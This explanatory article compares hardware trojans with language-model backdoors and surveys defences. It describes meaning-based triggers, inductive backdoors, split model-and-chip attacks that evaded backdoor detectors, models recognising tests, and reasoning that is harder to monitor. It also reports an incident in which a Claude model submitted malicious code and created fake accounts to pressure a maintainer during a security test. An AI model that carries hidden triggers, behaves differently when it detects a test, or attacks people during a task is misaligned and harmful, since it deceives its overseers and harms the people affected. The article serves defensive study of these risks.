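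A failed repair can be hard to recognise. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods of "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead, through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor. Similarly, if a developer doesn't know a backdoor's trigger, good answers after retraining could mean that the planted behaviour is gone or that the test didn't trigger it. Replacing a suspect chip with one from another supplier is more expensive than retraining a model, but it certainly removes the original trojan.

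### Triggers that depend on meaning

A hardware trojan responds to something a small circuit can detect, such as a particular number, a count or a temperature. A language model already distinguishes subjects, styles and intentions, so an attacker can use any of them as a trigger without building a detector. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that adds subtle security flaws only when the code appears to belong to an American organisation. The attacker could also require a particular company's name, for the same reason that a chip's attacker adds a second comparison.

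A model backdoor's payload can be as broad as a hardware trojan's. Shadow mode in the Leon3 processor could run any program, but King and colleagues had to write the program and send it to the chip. A backdoored model can instead use the skills it learned for legitimate work. If it can write good code, it can write code with a flaw that reviewers will miss, and adapt the flaw to each project.

A backdoor's behaviour may not appear in the training data at all. Banerjee and Aarne cite work on "inductive backdoors" by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model on the kindly goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of the robot in that film. Neither the date nor those goals appeared in the training data, and the model inferred them from what it had already learned about the films.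 A chip never acquires a trojan by generalising from its source code, so a complete reading of the design would cover every part of the trojan, however hard it was to recognise.

A broad trigger is riskier for the attacker, because ordinary users and testers will come across a subject or a style of writing far more often than a random 128-bit number. Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker might avoid the American-code trigger because it could go off too often during the developer's own tests. In both models and chips, the trigger that is hardest to guess is still an arbitrary string.

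They consider the worst long-term threat to be a model that has no trigger and pursues an attacker's interests whenever it sees an opportunity. In June 2026 they thought models weren't yet capable of this but might be soon.

### Behaving differently under test

A hardware trojan can avoid detection during testing by staying inactive until a set time has passed or the temperature drops below that of a laboratory. The attacker has to guess what will distinguish the laboratory from ordinary use and build a circuit that measures it. A tester who learns what the circuit measures can defeat the trojan, for example by cutting the power often enough that a timer never reaches the set time.

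A language model can recognise a test from its content, even if nobody planted that ability. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario with other models, as it reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so the lower attack rate could reflect better behaviour or better recognition of tests. Cutting the power wouldn't help, because the model makes the judgement afresh from each prompt.

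Examiners can sometimes read in a model's written reasoning that it has recognised a test, whereas a chip provides no such record. That evidence is becoming less reliable. Lindsey cites the system card (the developer's published test results) for Claude Mythos 5.2, which shows that it is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore wants to monitor the model's internal activity directly, which resembles measuring a chip's power use to try to detect a trojan that produces no visible output.

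These models are not known to contain backdoors, but a planted backdoor could use the same ability, with "this is not a test" as part of its trigger. The attacker then wouldn't have to predict what the tests would look like.

### Which chip defences carry over

The Trusted Foundry program relied on vetted staff. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that AI companies similarly run programmes against insider threats and require several people to approve any new model or change to a dataset. They note that senior executives may be able to override these controls. A more basic limit is that vetting covers only employees, whereas the person who poisoned DeepSeek's training data was an outsider with access to a public website.

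Process records carry over better from chips to model weights. A foundry's records can show that a batch of wafers waited too long, but nobody can replay the making of a wafer to see whether the same chip comes out. With reproducible training, an auditor can rerun every recorded step and check that it produces the same weights. Saving the weights at each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes for a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each. Hashes of those weights would fit in a few megabytes, but they are useful only if a rerun gives exactly the same numbers. Together, records and reproducible training would support the Pentagon's "evidence-based assurance" more strongly than chip factories can, though only for what happened after the training data was complete.

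Split manufacturing has a weaker counterpart in AI development. It hides each gate's purpose from the foundry because most attackers need to know it. Someone who poisons training data doesn't need to know what any neuron does, because training determines where in the network the backdoor goes. An AI company can usefully hide its data filter instead. Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving different teams different parts of the filter, so that no single employee knows how to get poisoned text past all of it. They add that this slows the work and leaves a few people with unusual power.

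Another suggestion is to buy models from several developers and have them check one another's work, much as King and colleagues considered running several chips side by side. Chips with the same specification and no trojans give the same answer, so any disagreement is suspicious, but language models often disagree even without backdoors. Comparing their answers works for a sum or a piece of code that one can test, and much less well for a policy briefing. Models trained on the same poisoned websites could also share a backdoor.

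Scrambling inputs works least well, because a model, like the control logic of a processor, has to be able to read its input. A developer could have each prompt reworded before it reaches the model, which would break up most fixed phrases, including "violet harbour", unless the rewording kept them as names. A trigger based on meaning would survive, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

Banerjee and Aarne put more hope in restricting what a suspect model can do, an approach researchers call AI control. The operator assumes that the model may be compromised, gives it narrow tasks in an isolated system and monitors what it does. BlueChip similarly removed suspicious logic from a processor and used software to do that logic's work. But BlueChip could compute the correct result of an instruction another way, which isn't possible for most of a language model's work.

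### Attacks divided between model and chip

All these checks on a model assume that the chip running it does the arithmetic correctly, and two groups have shown what can happen if it doesn't.

In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put the whole backdoor in the accelerator, a chip that speeds up neural networks, and left the model's file unchanged. When the altered accelerator runs the chosen model, it uses different values for 30 of the weights. The team added the trojan to a commercial accelerator design running a network that recognises traffic signs. The network classified a stop sign as a right-of-way sign when a mark covered 6.25% of the picture, but classified ordinary signs correctly. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and no slower. Comparing the file's hash with the developer's would not reveal the backdoor, because the two would match.

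The attack is demanding because the attacker must alter the accelerator during design or manufacture and later gain access to the device to load the 30 values. The network was also tiny. Those 30 weights were 0.069% of the total, which implies about 43,000 weights in all.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between the model and the chip. It changes the weights of at most three neurons and adds a small trojan to the chip. Neither part does much harm alone. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the altered model misclassified fewer than 1% of images containing the trigger when it ran on a clean chip. On the altered chip, the simplest version of the attack made every model tested misclassify all such images, across all four image datasets. A version spread over several neurons succeeded about 95% of the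 time.

Two well-known programs for finding backdoored models, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, found nothing wrong with the weights. They look for a trigger that makes the model give a wrong answer, and this model's trigger doesn't cause one. Retraining and removing neurons didn't help either. In one trial, the defender retrained the model on real examples of the trigger, and its response to the trigger grew stronger.

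Amgain and colleagues describe the hardware part as undetectable but didn't test this. They argued that ordinary testing would be impractical and that the extra circuitry, usually no more than about 0.1% of the chip's area, would be indistinguishable from normal manufacturing variation. That argument is reasonable for power measurements but doesn't apply to photographs, which the blue team in the 2023 trial used to find all 16 added cells. An inspector with a clean layout file would have a good chance of finding HAMLOCK's extra gates, but if the attacker worked at the design house, the layout file would contain those gates too.

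Both attacks target image classifiers on specialised chips, such as those in cars and cameras. Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's inventors, told Help Net Security that the method should also work on language models running on such chips, and that the group is developing a version. Bhunia recommends checking the manufactured silicon for trojans and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

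Exact arithmetic might offer another defence. On ordinary hardware, two makers' chips give slightly different results for the same model, so a small discrepancy isn't evidence of a trojan. If both chips follow a method like CertiSum's, their results should match to the last bit, and each chip can serve as a golden reference for the other. An operator could then run important decisions on both and investigate any difference. That would double the computation for those decisions, and it would catch the trojan only when the trigger arrived. It also wouldn't expose a backdoor that is entirely in the weights, because two chips without trojans would compute the same wrong answer.
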